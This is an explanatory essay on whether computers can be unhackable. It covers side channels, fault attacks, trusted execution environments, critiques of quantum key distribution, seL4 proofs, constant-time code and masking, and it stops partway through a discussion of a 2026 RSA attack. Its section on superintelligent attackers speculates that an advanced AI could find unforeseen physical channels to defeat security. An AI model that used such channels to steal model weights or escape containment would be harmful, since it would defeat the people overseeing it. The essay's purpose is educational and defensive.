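# Why no computing system can be regarded as unhackable: physical side channels and the limits of secure infrastructure

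## Keys, side channels and what a security guarantee covers

A side-channel attack recovers a secret from the physical behaviour of the machine that uses it, such as how long a computation takes, how much current it draws, what it radiates or which parts of memory it touches. These attacks work without breaking the mathematics of encryption. They matter because much of what computers keep private depends on a few short secrets, which some physical device has to hold while it works with them. These secrets protect bank transfers and also model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model (anyone who copies the weights has the model). Engineers have known about the problem for decades and have built many defences. People disagree about whether the defences can ever be complete, partly because they mean different things by "secure".

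### What a key does

A cryptographic key is a secret number that lets its holder decrypt data or sign messages. The encryption method is usually public. Anyone can read the full specification of AES, a widely used standard cipher, so the secrecy of data encrypted with it depends entirely on keeping the key secret.

A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, which allows 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38, far too many to guess. Valsorda's *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* considers a smaller, 64-bit key and a processor that tests one candidate every five nanoseconds. That processor would need nearly 3,000 years to try every key. A 64-bit key is still unsafe, because the work can be divided evenly among processors, and 65,536 of them would finish in about 16 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key takes 2^64 times as much work as a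 64-bit key. The same 65,536 processors would need roughly 8 × 10^17 years, some sixty million times the age of the universe. Even with a million times more processors, the search would take about sixty times the age of the universe.

Quantum computers would not make it practical to guess an AES-128 key. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, cuts the number of steps from 2^128 to about the square root, 2^64, but the steps have to run one after another, and splitting them across machines loses much of the gain. Valsorda estimates that breaking AES-128 within ten years would take 140 trillion quantum circuits of 724 error-corrected qubits each, all running in parallel. A different quantum algorithm, Shor's, would break public-key methods such as RSA, which is why standards bodies are replacing them. The claim that mathematics protects the key therefore depends on the cipher, and for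 AES it is very strong, provided nobody finds a flaw in the cipher itself.

This arithmetic assumes that the attacker guesses the whole key and learns only whether the guess was right. A machine using a key leaks more than that. Suppose some measurement lets the attacker test one byte of the key at a time. A byte has 256 possible values and a 128-bit key has sixteen bytes, so there are 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates to check instead of 2^128. Each extra byte adds only 256 more, so a longer key gives almost no extra protection. Tampere University's course material *Side-channel and fault attacks (advanced)* explains that attacks that measure power use work roughly like this. They need large sets of measurements and considerable statistical analysis, but still take orders of magnitude less effort than guessing the whole key.

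### Side channels, fault attacks and covert channels

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation from which someone can infer its secrets. The glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as examples. TechTarget's *What is a side-channel attack?* uses the analogy of someone trying to find out where a car has been. They could follow it directly, but the side-channel approach is to take measurements from the car afterwards, such as its odometer reading, which doesn't identify the destination but rules out places that are too near or too far away.

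In *Security* (2024), Gruss, a researcher at Graz University of Technology, distinguishes a side channel from ordinary measurement by what the observer infers from the result. Timing a memory access is ordinary engineering, but it becomes a side channel when the observer uses the timings to work out when somebody pressed a key. This is partly why side channels are so hard to design out. Any feature that makes a processor faster in some cases than in others exposes whatever decides between those cases to anyone who can measure the time.

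In a fault attack, the attacker interferes with the device's operation. MITRE's *Side-Channel Attack*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, distinguishes passive observation from deliberate disturbance, such as a supply voltage glitch or a laser pulse, that flips bits or makes a device skip a check. The entry classes both as side channels, but keeping them apart is clearer. A brief drop in voltage can make a processor skip or misread an instruction. If the skipped instruction was the one that rejects unsigned software, the unsigned software runs. In other fault attacks, the device finishes its computation but produces a wrong result, which gives the attacker information about the key.

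A covert channel is a hidden path by which a program deliberately sends data out. A program that holds a secret but has no permission to send it anywhere can still vary something an outsider can observe, for example by keeping the processor busy for a one and idle for a zero. The physics may be the same as in a side channel, but the defences differ. Programmers protect keys with constant-time code, whose running time and memory addresses do not depend on secret data. This prevents accidental leaks, but it does not stop a program from deliberately varying its timing to send a message.

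### How memory holds a bit

A computer keeps most of the data it is working on in DRAM, its main memory. DRAM stores each bit in a cell with a tiny capacitor, which is either charged or empty. The charge leaks away, so the hardware has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second. The cells lie in rows, and to read any of them the chip first copies the whole row into a buffer. Gruss illustrates how, because the rows are packed so tightly, frequent access to one row makes cells in nearby rows leak faster, sometimes until bits flip. Other activity in the same chip can therefore disturb the charge that stores a key. The memory chips are also separate from the processor, so unless the data is encrypted first, a key moving between them crosses the circuit board in plain form.

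### Three attackers

Whether any of this endangers a given key depends on who is attacking. A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do, and a security guarantee covers nothing outside it. Three example attackers show how much the answer varies.

The first kind of attacker, such as another customer renting space on the same server, can only run an ordinary program on the machine. The operating system stops that program from reading anyone else's memory, but the program still shares hardware with its victim, including the cache, a small, fast store inside the processor for recently used data. Gruss shows that when two programs share a piece of memory, the attacker's program can time its own access to it, and fast access means the victim used that piece a moment ago.

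An attacker who controls the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one server and normally controls them, can do far more. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) says such an attacker can read and write any region of the server's memory, choose which physical memory each of a virtual machine's addresses refers to, and pause, copy or move the machine. On a conventional server, this amounts to total compromise without any side channel. The attacker may be a criminal who has broken in or an employee of the cloud company with the right password.

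The remaining attacker can touch the hardware. This person can disturb the supply voltage, open the chip package, or fit an interposer, a circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot to observe or alter the traffic. Such attacks require specialised equipment and physical possession of the running machine, but no password. The three attackers therefore cannot be ranked simply by how much access they have, since a technician in the server room may have no login.

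### What a TEE and attestation promise

Chip makers built the trusted execution environment (TEE) mainly to defend against an attacker who controls the hypervisor. A TEE is a processor feature meant to keep code and data secret even from whoever controls the server's software. In AMD's version, which Asad and colleagues describe, a small security processor on the chip generates a separate key for each virtual machine, and that key never leaves the chip in readable form. Data are unencrypted inside the processor, but the memory controller encrypts them when they go to DRAM and decrypts them when they return. The hypervisor can still read the memory but sees only ciphertext, and on the newest chips an optional setting hides the ciphertext too. The hardware also checks each access, so that a virtual machine reading its own private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error. The TEE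 does not guarantee that the virtual machine will keep running, since whoever controls the server's power can turn it off.

A remote customer still needs a reason to believe that these protections are switched on. Attestation is meant to provide it, through a signed statement from the chip about which software it runs and in what protected state. When the virtual machine starts, the security processor computes a fingerprint of the machine's initial contents and signs a report containing it, using a key derived from fuses set in the factory. The customer checks the signature against AMD's certificates and the fingerprint against the expected one. The IETF's *RFC 9334* gives the example of a bank's system that refuses to deal with another system until it has seen evidence that the other is in a good state. Attestation establishes only the software's identity, so the chip will also sign for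 approved software that has a security hole. It also depends on the signing key staying secret, and researchers exposed the key on first-generation chips of this type by extracting the secret from which it is derived.

### Two meanings of "unhackable"

Asad and colleagues, who work at the company Confidential.ai and not at AMD, state that the threat model excludes side channels and invasive physical attacks, though AMD has added defences against several side channels. The same cloud company usually runs the hypervisor and owns the building, and under this model it is untrusted in the first role but trusted in the second. According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), Intel also excludes side channels and sophisticated physical attacks.

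"Unhackable" can mean secure against every possible attacker, or secure against the attackers within a stated threat model. Sellers can usually defend the second meaning, but buyers tend to assume the first.

Microsoft's Xbox One, a games console from 2013, gained a public reputation as unhackable and later lost it. Its threat model was unusually harsh because the attacker was the console's owner, who might want to run pirated games. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk on how Microsoft secured the console, Chen (2019) treats everything read from flash storage, the hard drive and even DRAM as untrustworthy. According to an attendee's account in 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than the price of ten games, about $600, but excluded from its threat model attackers who would spend thousands of dollars on the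 tools that chip makers use to analyse their own silicon.

The Xbox One's security held for about twelve years. In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated an attack that uses two precisely timed voltage drops to cause faults in the first code the console runs. That code is part of the silicon, so no update can repair it on affected consoles. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the odds of both faults succeeding at about one in 10,000 attempts, even after millions of runs to find the right settings.

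In the broad sense, the Xbox One was never unhackable, and its designers had not assumed that it was. Whether it was unhackable in the narrow sense is harder to judge. The threat model included physical tampering by the owner, and the abstract of Gaasedelen's talk, RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), describes the start-up code as built to withstand several targeted glitches. But the custom instruments and the long search surely cost him more than ten games. Repeating the attack might cost less, since TechSpot mentions speculation that developers will build an add-on chip to automate it. A threat model that includes a price, such as $600, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the price applies to the first break or to later copies.

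Researchers have broken current TEE designs by tampering with the memory hardware. Asad and colleagues reply that these results "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. That is logically sound, but it offers little comfort to a customer whose data has been read. ANSSI (2025), the French cybersecurity agency, says the technology adds a significant layer of defence but is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. Both positions can be right, because Asad and colleagues are describing what the guarantee covers, while ANSSI is considering what the customer needs.

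### Three views

One response is that every physical computer can be broken. Computing takes time, draws power and requires stored charge, so an attacker with enough access and patience will extract the secret. On this view, the Xbox One's security only delayed a successful attack for twelve years.

Others hold that security can be proved within stated assumptions. A break then shows which assumption was false, and the task is to state the assumptions honestly and build hardware that meets them. The third view is that security depends on the attacker's cost, so it is most useful to compare what an attack on a machine costs with what the secret is worth. Microsoft's $600 figure is an example of this approach.

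These views are partly compatible, since a person can believe both that every machine can be broken in principle and that hardly any are worth the trouble. The real disagreements are about facts. One is whether a defender can shrink the leak through power use and emissions until it is useless, or can only force the attacker to collect more traces (a trace is one recording of power use or emissions during one run of a computation). Another is whether an attacker can read a key out of the memory chips, and whether encrypting the memory prevents this. If attacks work from a distance, guards and locked doors count for less, which weakens the cost view. Attacks may also become cheaper if AI systems can take over the slow, skilled work that made the Xbox attack so expensive. And the operator of a data centre that runs AI models has to give the owners of the weights some guarantee, even though its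 own staff can touch the hardware.

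## The view that every physical computer can be broken

The argument that attackers can break any computer starts from the fact that a computer is a physical object, and its hardware leaks information through side channels whatever its programs are written to output. Programming courses teach that a program produces output only through designated routes, such as printing text or sending data over a network, so it can keep a secret by never outputting it. Genkin, Pachmanov and colleagues (2016), in *Physical Key Extraction Attacks on PCs*, call this control over outputs "a convenient fiction".

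Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A processor computes by moving electric charge, which takes energy.
2. How much charge moves, and when, depends on the data, including any key in use.
3. Some effect of that movement leaves the machine.
4. A good enough measurement of what leaves therefore recovers the secret.

Little in the argument for this view is open to dispute until its conclusion. Genkin and colleagues describe in detail how a computation can leak as sound. The power drawn by a PC's processor and related chips varies by many watts depending on the computation, and the changing currents make components in the power supply vibrate, producing a faint, high-pitched whine. The voltage of a laptop's metal parts fluctuates too, because their connection to earth is imperfect. Engineers can weaken effects like these, but nobody has built a useful computer in which no physical quantity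 depends on the data. It is hard to see how anyone could, since the data are themselves stored charge.

In an online comment about AI and security, Ian Klatzco suspects that an advanced AI will be able to exploit physical side channels "until we completely solve physics", and he doubts that security is solvable at all. He thinks that even if programmers eliminated memory errors and specified mathematically what their code should do, the code would still interact with the world in ways the specification left out. He asks physicists to comment.

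### Bernstein on quantum cryptography

Quantum key distribution (QKD) is the hardest test of the argument, because companies sell it as secure by the laws of physics. QKD lets two people, Alice and Bob, agree on a key by exchanging single particles of light, called photons. In the best-known version, BB84, Alice encodes each random bit in the polarisation of a photon, using one of two encodings, called bases, which she chooses at random. An eavesdropper, Eve, who measures a photon without knowing the basis will often disturb it, and Alice and Bob can detect the disturbance by comparing a sample of their results. In 2016 the manufacturer ID Quantique advertised this as "absolute security, guaranteed by the fundamental laws of physics".

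Bernstein (2018), in *Is the security of quantum cryptography guaranteed by the laws of physics?*, asks what theorem could support such a guarantee. It would have to state the laws of physics, describe what Alice and Bob physically do, and conclude that Eve cannot learn the key. He finds no such theorem. The published proofs never use Maxwell's equations, which govern electricity and magnetism, although QKD equipment is full of electronics. They assume that Eve learns only from the photons and the public messages. But Alice's equipment has to set each photon's polarisation, so her secret choice of basis also exists as an electrical signal inside that equipment.

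Bernstein argues that the laws of physics pose serious obstacles to keeping those signals private, and that every QKD security proof ignores these obstacles. This is a narrower claim than that QKD is broken. If Eve can always observe some of Alice's private actions, the theorems are still valid, but no real device satisfies their assumptions.

Bernstein says that putting Alice's equipment in a metal enclosure scrambles the escaping signal without removing it. He doesn't expect distance to help much either. Judging from sonar, radar, X-ray tomography and similar techniques, he thinks the resources needed to steal a physically encoded secret grow only polynomially with distance. If they grow with the square of the distance, for example, keeping Eve a thousand times farther away means she needs a million times the resources. Adding twenty bits to a key makes guessing it harder by about the same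 factor, with almost no extra work for the defender.

Bernstein also appeals to the holographic principle, a conjecture from quantum gravity that a distant surface carries a complete description of everything we experience. This is the weakest part of the paper, because the principle may not hold so generally, as he allows, and even if a complete description exists, it doesn't follow that anyone could collect and decode it. His argument from electromagnetism works without the holographic principle.

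Bernstein describes an attack in which Eve sets up a large array of radio receivers before Alice and Bob begin, and records everything. He estimates that storing a gigabyte per second would cost about a million dollars a year. Eve also records the surroundings with cameras, microphones and other sensors, because nearby objects reflect radio waves and alter the signal. She then computes which secrets best explain the recordings. She can do this years later on better computers, which contradicts an industry white paper's claim that any attack on QKD must happen in real time.

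Bernstein has no experimental evidence that this attack works, and he grants that the best algorithm might need a million years. There is also a physical reason for doubt, since some of the noise that masks a faint signal is thermal noise in the receivers themselves, which no camera can record. But Bernstein argues that a seller who invokes the laws of physics has to prove that those laws make the attack fail.

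Bernstein reports that defenders of quantum key distribution (QKD) tend to answer that the leaked signal would be too weak to pick up. He accepts that this may be true in some cases, but the security would then depend on the limits of the eavesdropper's equipment, which somebody would have to analyse. Others blame the leaks on today's devices and expect later devices to fix them. Bernstein asks what a device without leaks would look like and has found no description of one.

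### Attacks on real QKD equipment

Leaks of this kind have affected QKD from the start. The first prototype's power supplies made different noises for different polarisations, so Gilles Brassard, a co-inventor of BB84, joked that it was secure against any deaf eavesdropper. Bernstein adds that such an eavesdropper could have used an oscilloscope and a small coil of wire.

Researchers have since broken several commercial systems, sometimes by interfering with the equipment. In one family of attacks, Eve shines bright light into Bob's detectors, which then stop responding to single photons and register only the stronger pulses she sends. She can then control Bob's results without causing the errors that would normally reveal her. ID Quantique responded by randomly varying its detectors' efficiency to expose such interference. In 2016 tests that Bernstein cites, Huang and colleagues found that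 this countermeasure stopped the original attack but not a modified version.

Successful attacks on QKD products are good evidence against the advertising, but weaker evidence that every possible device can be broken. Scarani and Kurtsiefer, who surveyed earlier attacks and are generally sceptical of QKD's security, still think that engineers could make it secure in principle. Bernstein objects that this assumes Alice and Bob can act unobserved, which is the point in dispute. He has not shown that an attacker could extract a key from every device, and his critics have not described a device that leaks no secrets.

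### Superintelligent attackers

The AI version of the argument adds an attacker cleverer than any human. In 2023, researchers recovered a key from a smart card by filming the power light on its reader. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) could destroy humanity. According to Marginal Revolution's *Black Magic Technology* (2023), he called the attack a good example of what a superintelligence could do that nobody would have predicted and that would seem to require magical powers.

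The reasoning behind this view is better than the word "magical" suggests, because failing to see how an attack could work is poor evidence that it is impossible. Asked in advance, most people would have said that a power light flickers too faintly and too fast for a camera to read a key from it. They would have been wrong, and confident only because they couldn't think of a method. The claim is that physics sets the real limits, and that these may lie far beyond the ones a system's designers had in mind. It doesn't imply that a superintelligence could do everything, such as travel faster than light.

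Even a mathematical proof can leave a gap of this kind. Suppose engineers prove, down to the layout of the transistors, that a program never writes to a certain part of memory. They have assumed that memory cells keep their contents until something writes to them. The bit flips that Gruss illustrates break this assumption, so the program might change that part of memory without writing to it.

Some participants in online debates about AI risk go further and claim that only a superintelligence could build a reasonably complicated system that is secure against one. Their main reason is that an attack can combine several layers of a system and look harmless in each, so defenders who examine one layer at a time will miss it. For instance, a program can vary the speed of a hard drive so that a nearby microphone picks up data from a computer with no network connection. Someone checking the software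 would see only odd drive activity, and someone checking the room only a microphone.

Opponents in the same debates reply that this picture comes from a biased sample, because researchers get paid and journalists get a story when an attack works, while hardly anyone writes about failed ones. They add that hardware attacks are difficult. To flip a useful bit in memory, an attacker may need to know exactly which machine is the target and which error-correcting code it uses, and the same attack may fail on the next machine. One engineer complains that these attacks practically require the target's cooperation, such as running the attacker's code, so access matters more than the attacker's intelligence. Another critic concedes that an uncontrolled superintelligence would win eventually, but thinks that even a delay would be valuable.

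The complaint about the sample is fair, although spy agencies don't publish their working attacks either. Both sides are partly right about how much an attacker's intelligence matters. Even a superintelligence can't extract more information about a key from a recording than the recording contains. But it could choose better measurements and find channels that nobody had considered, especially in a complicated system, so it is reasonable to distrust any list of known side channels. The claim that no human-built system could survive is still a forecast about an attacker nobody has encountered, and demonstrations by human researchers can't settle it.

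### From a leak to a key

The claim that a good enough measurement of a leak will reveal the secret depends on what "good enough" means. If it means good enough to recover the secret, the claim is true by definition, but it doesn't show that anyone can make such a measurement. If it means good enough to pick up some of the signal, the claim is false.

A computer can leak a lot of information without revealing a cryptographic key. Genkin and colleagues mention that fan speed and temperature show how busy a machine is, and that someone who taps its mains supply can identify which web pages its browser loads. They treat stealing a key as a separate and harder problem, because programmers write the code that handles keys to resist attack. They still extracted keys from laptops, using specially constructed messages that made the decryption software amplify its own leak. The same distinction applies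 to AI models, where the layer structure is the model's design and the weights are a much larger secret. According to Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna*, researchers led by Han Jun at KAIST in South Korea used radio leakage to reconstruct a model's layer structure through a wall, with up to 97.6 per cent accuracy.

The owner may also change the key before enough information has leaked. Suppose each use of a 128-bit key lets Eve rule out 0.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. After about 44,000 uses, 2^64 candidates remain, few enough to search. If the owner changes the key after 10,000 uses, Eve has reduced the number of candidates by a factor of about 22,000, but more than 2^113 remain, and she has to start again with the new key. Real leaks rarely reveal the same amount with each use, and some secrets, such as those that chip makers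 set in fuses at the factory, are hard to change at all. Changing keys also fails if a single use reveals enough, and it doesn't protect old messages once Eve has recovered the old key.

In 2002 the physicist Terry Rudolph asked whether a defender could limit the leak to "an exponentially small amount of useful information", which would be nearly as good as no leak. Bernstein thinks not, at least against an attacker with unlimited resources. But one of the defences he suggests shows how much depends on the attacker's equipment. It is a form of masking, which splits a secret into random shares so that no single measured value depends on the secret. The device stores a 0 as a random string of four bits with an even number of ones, and a 1 as a random string of four bits with an odd number.

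Suppose that Eve can guess each stored bit correctly 55 per cent of the time, that her errors are independent, and that the device picks a fresh string for every use. She then guesses the secret bit correctly only 50.005 per cent of the time. She needs about a million times as many observations to be as sure of the secret bit as she would be without the masking, and each further share multiplies that number by another hundred. But if a better receiver lets her guess each stored bit correctly 95 per cent of the time, she gets the secret bit right about 83 per cent of the time and needs only a few observations. The defence therefore works only while Eve's measurements are noisy, and she can buy better equipment to reduce the noise.

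An attack that is possible may still be impractical. In the power-light attack, according to Schneier on Security's *Power LED Side-Channel Attack* (2023), the camera had to film for 65 minutes while the card reader ran constantly, and from 60 feet away it needed the room lights off. Few card readers run constantly outside a laboratory. The post praises the research but describes the attack as unlikely to recover keys in the real world soon.

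Nobody has shown how to build a machine that leaks nothing, so the argument from physics succeeds against anyone who promises absolute security. But it gives no reason to think that every attack is feasible, since a leak may be too faint, too slow or too expensive to use. Bernstein accepts this, and advises Alice and Bob to give up on guarantees from physics, assume that Eve can spend at most some amount *C*, and make sure that every attack costs more than that.

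## The view that security can be proved

Bernstein complained that quantum cryptography's theorems leave out the equipment. Engineers who think security can be proved treat this as a problem to fix by finding assumptions that a real machine can meet.

The main attraction of a proof is that it covers attacks nobody has thought of. Testing a million inputs leaves a cleverer attacker free to try a different one, while a proof covers every possible input. If a program provably never writes outside the memory reserved for it, even a superintelligence can't find an input that makes it do so. Any new attack has to exploit something the proof's assumptions left out, so the security a proof provides depends on those assumptions.

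### Verified software

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. It has roughly 10,000 lines of code. Its developers wrote a precise specification of the kernel's behaviour and proved that the code follows it, with a computer checking every step. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, this proof rules out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for data. Further proofs show that one program can't alter or read another's data without permission. On some processors, an automatic tool also checks the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

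The proofs assume that the hardware works as specified and that nobody has tampered with it, so they don't cover a voltage glitch like the one that defeated the Xbox One. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the mathematical model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can flow. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case." In practice, the proof covers places inside the kernel where one program could leave data for another to find, but it doesn't cover leaks through timing.

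That omission mattered because attacks such as Spectre use timing to extract secrets from programs that contain no errors. Ge, Yarom and Heiser argued in 2018 that an operating system can't close these channels alone, because chip makers don't guarantee any way to clear all the hidden state that programs share. They asked for a new contract between hardware and software, since only chip makers could supply the guarantee that the proof had correctly listed as missing.

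seL4 has done well within its assumptions. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested it in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). Researchers first rebuilt the software of a commercial quadcopter, and it withstood attackers who had succeeded against an unsecured version. They then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In one test, professional attackers who started with control of part of the helicopter's computer failed to reach the rest in the six weeks they were given.

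*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a helicopter flight from a Boeing site in Arizona in February 2017, during which the safety pilot never touched the controls. The helicopter was under attack from malicious camera software and from a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. The attacks took over some subsystems but didn't affect the flight.

Most of the helicopter's software was unverified. The engineers put the parts they didn't trust into separate compartments and relied on seL4 to isolate them, so a flaw in the camera software gave an attacker access only to the camera. Boeing's own engineers did most of the conversion, which suggests that the method doesn't need a team of proof specialists for every product. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2025) presents this kind of step-by-step retrofit as a typical use. Because the attacks in the trials came through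 software, the trials are good evidence that the system resists attackers who send malicious data or run malicious code, but no evidence that it resists someone with a probe or an antenna.

### Constant-time code

Programmers who write encryption software usually guard against timing leaks themselves. If a program works through a key one bit at a time and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1, its running time reveals how many ones the key contains, and its use of the cache may reveal where they are. Constant-time code does the multiplication every time and then selects the right result without branching. If *x* is the result with the multiplication and *y* the result without it, the code builds a mask *m*, which is all ones if the key bit is 1 and all zeros otherwise, and computes (*m* AND *x*) OR (NOT *m* AND *y*). This gives *x* when the bit is 1 and *y* when it is 0, and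 the processor executes the same instructions either way.

A tool can prove that code always executes the same instructions and accesses the same addresses, whatever the key, by comparing two runs with different keys. An observer who sees only the instructions and addresses then learns nothing about the key. The proof assumes that running time depends on nothing else, but the processor's designers are free to change what it depends on.

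In *Testing side-channel security of cryptographic implementations against future microarchitectures*, Barthe, Chuengsatiansup and colleagues (2024) tested how 18 optimisations that researchers had proposed for future processors would affect 25 implementations of eight cryptographic methods from five popular libraries. Every implementation would leak information that depended on a secret, and some would leak enough for an attacker to recover the key. Some of the leaks existed only because of coding habits that programmers had adopted to prevent leaks.

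An optimisation called a silent store shows how that can happen. Suppose a program swaps two values if a key bit is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0. Constant-time code writes both values back in either case, so the number of writes doesn't depend on the key bit. A processor with silent stores skips any write that wouldn't change the contents of memory. The writes then take less time when the key bit is 0, so their timing reveals the bit that the extra writes were meant to hide.

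Since these optimisations were proposals, the study doesn't show that the 25 implementations leak on today's machines. But in 2024, an attack called GoFetch extracted keys from constant-time programs on Apple's M1 chips, which, to save time, fetch the contents of whatever address a piece of data appears to contain. Other researchers have extracted keys from constant-time code by watching how a server's encrypted memory changes.

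Compilers can also undo constant-time code, according to Thomas Pornin's paper *Constant-Time Code: The Pessimist Case*, whose main points are quoted in an online discussion titled *Constant-time coding will soon become infeasible*. Compilers translate a programmer's code into machine instructions and look for faster ways to do the same job. They increasingly recognise the mask trick and turn it back into a branch. Some compilers work while the program is running, when they can see the data. Pornin thinks outsiders will be unable to inspect similar translation inside processors. He doubts that the companies responsible for all these layers will ever cooperate closely enough to guarantee timing across them.

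Some participants in the discussion are less pessimistic. Programmers can write the sensitive parts directly in machine instructions, which avoids the compiler. Intel and Arm offer settings under which certain instructions take the same time whatever the data, and RISC-V, an open processor design, has an extension called Zkt that provides a similar guarantee for a fixed list of instructions. A commenter also suggests letting programmers label a variable as secret, so that the compiler would not apply any optimisation that could reveal it. Guarantees like these allow a proof about code to support some conclusions about how long a real processor takes to run it, but they don't cover power use.

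### Masking

A processor that takes the same time for every key still moves different amounts of charge for different keys. Masking hides the difference by splitting the secret into random shares, as in Bernstein's four-bit strings. With *d* shares, a secret bit is *s* = *s*₁ ⊕ *s*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *s*_d, where ⊕ is exclusive-or (0 when two bits match, 1 when they differ). The device picks all but one of the shares at random and sets the last so that the equation holds. Any *d* − 1 of the shares are random bits that carry no information about *s*.

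The difficulty is computing with the shares without recombining them. In *Private Circuits* (2003), Ishai, Sahai and Wagner considered an attacker with *t* probes, each of which reads one wire in a circuit perfectly. A circuit is secure in their model if the values on any *t* wires, taken together, have the same probabilities whatever the secret is. They showed how to convert any circuit into a secure one, which is larger by a factor that grows roughly as *t*².

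Exclusive-or is easy, because the device can combine matching shares separately. AND is harder. With two shares each, *a* = *a*₁ ⊕ *a*₂ and *b* = *b*₁ ⊕ *b*₂, and their product is

*ab* = *a*₁*b*₁ ⊕ *a*₁*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₂.

It is tempting to use the first two terms as one share of the answer and the last two as the other. But the first two add up to *a*₁*b*, so whenever that wire carries a 1, the attacker knows that *b* is 1. Ishai and colleagues' method adds a fresh random bit *r*:

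*c*₁ = *a*₁*b*₁ ⊕ *r*

*c*₂ = ((*r* ⊕ *a*₁*b*₂) ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁) ⊕ *a*₂*b*₂

The two copies of *r* cancel when the shares are combined, and until then *r* hides the sums. The brackets matter because, if the circuit added *a*₁*b*₂ and *a*₂*b*₁ before bringing in *r*, one wire would always carry 0 when *a* and *b* are both 0, and would carry 1 half the time otherwise.

Real attackers usually get noisy readings of all the wires rather than perfect readings of a few. Duc, Dziembowski and Faust proved in 2014 that a circuit that resists enough probes also resists this kind of attacker, provided the noise is strong enough. To estimate the protection roughly, we can write each share as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, so that the secret is the product of the shares. Each measurement contains a signal of size *g* from one share, plus random noise of typical size *σ*. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is *g*²/*σ*².

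The attacker multiplies the *d* measurements from each trace. When noise dominates, the result contains a signal of size *g*^d buried in noise of size about *σ*^d. Averaging *N* traces reduces the noise by a factor of √*N*, so the secret starts to show when *g*^d is about *σ*^d/√*N*. Rearranging gives

*N* ≈ (*σ*²/*g*²)^d = (1/SNR)^d.

For an SNR of 0.01, the formula gives the following, with one share meaning no masking:

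| Shares (*d*) | Traces needed at SNR 0.01 | Time at 1,000 traces a second | Traces needed at SNR 0.1 | Products the device computes per AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 seconds | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10 seconds | 100 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 1,000 | 9 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and an attacker who wants to be confident of the answer needs several times more traces. With five shares, the attacker would need ten billion traces, which would take nearly four months to record, while the device would compute 25 products for each AND. This is close to what Rudolph asked for, since the attacker's work grows exponentially with the number of shares and the defender's grows only with the square of that number.

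Better equipment removes much of this protection, as with Bernstein's strings. Raising the SNR from 0.01 to 0.1 makes three shares a thousand times easier to defeat, and at an SNR near 1 the formula implies almost no protection, however many shares there are.

The calculation also assumes that each share leaks separately, which is often false on a real chip. A logic gate responds to each input as it arrives, so its output may change several times before settling. Engineers call these temporary changes glitches. If *r* arrives late, the circuit briefly computes *a*₁*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁ without it, which the brackets were supposed to prevent, and the glitch draws power. In 2005, Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald used glitches to attack AES hardware whose masking was sound in theory.

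The following year, Nikova, Rechberger and Rijmen proposed dividing the circuit into blocks that each lack at least one share of every secret, so no flicker inside a block can depend on all the shares. This restores the proof if the blocks don't influence each other. But neighbouring wires are electrically coupled. The energy needed to switch one depends slightly on whether the other is switching too, so two shares on adjacent wires can produce a leak that depends on both. De Cnudde and colleagues reported in 2017 that this coupling can undermine masked hardware.

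If such an effect joins two of three shares, the exponent in the formula drops from 3 to 2. At the same SNR, the attacker would need 10,000 traces instead of a million. Coupling is usually faint, so the joint signal has a lower SNR and the number of traces needed falls by less. Coupling also depends on the chip's physical layout, so nobody can rule it out from a circuit diagram. Masking makes attacks harder even when its assumptions hold only approximately, but how much harder has to be measured on the finished chip.

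### The mathematics is an assumption too

Even a device that leaked nothing would depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, and nobody has proved this hardness for any cipher in everyday use. For public-key methods, a proof that no efficient attack exists would also settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. Cryptographers believe the problems behind these ciphers are hard because capable people have tried for decades to solve them and failed.

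An attack on RSA in September 2026 shows what can go wrong. An RSA public key contains two numbers, *e* and a larger number *n* that is the product of two secret primes. To sign a message *m*, the owner finds a number whose *e*-th power leaves remainder *m* when divided by *n*. Anyone who knows the primes can easily compute this *e*-th root. An attacker who can factor *n* can therefore forge signatures, but nobody has proved that forging them requires factoring *n*.

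*When e-th Roots Become Easier Than Factoring* (Joux, Naccache and Thomé, 2007) had already described an attack that doesn't require factoring. The attacker first gets temporary access to an oracle, meaning any service that takes roots of numbers the attacker chooses. After enough answers and a great deal of computing, the attacker can take roots without the oracle. In 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego and Inria in France carried out the attack on a 1024-bit key. Schneier (2026) stresses in *Entries Tagged "RSA"* that the attack forges signatures but doesn't recover the private key, and that it took 1,380 core-years (years of work by a single processor core) spread over five months.

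The Tom's Hardware article *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives these estimates of the number of operations:

| Key length | By factoring | By the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | 2^80 | 2^65 |
| 2048 bits | 2^112 | 2^90 |
| 3072 bits | 2^128 | 2^105 |
| 4096 bits | 2^144 | 2^119 |

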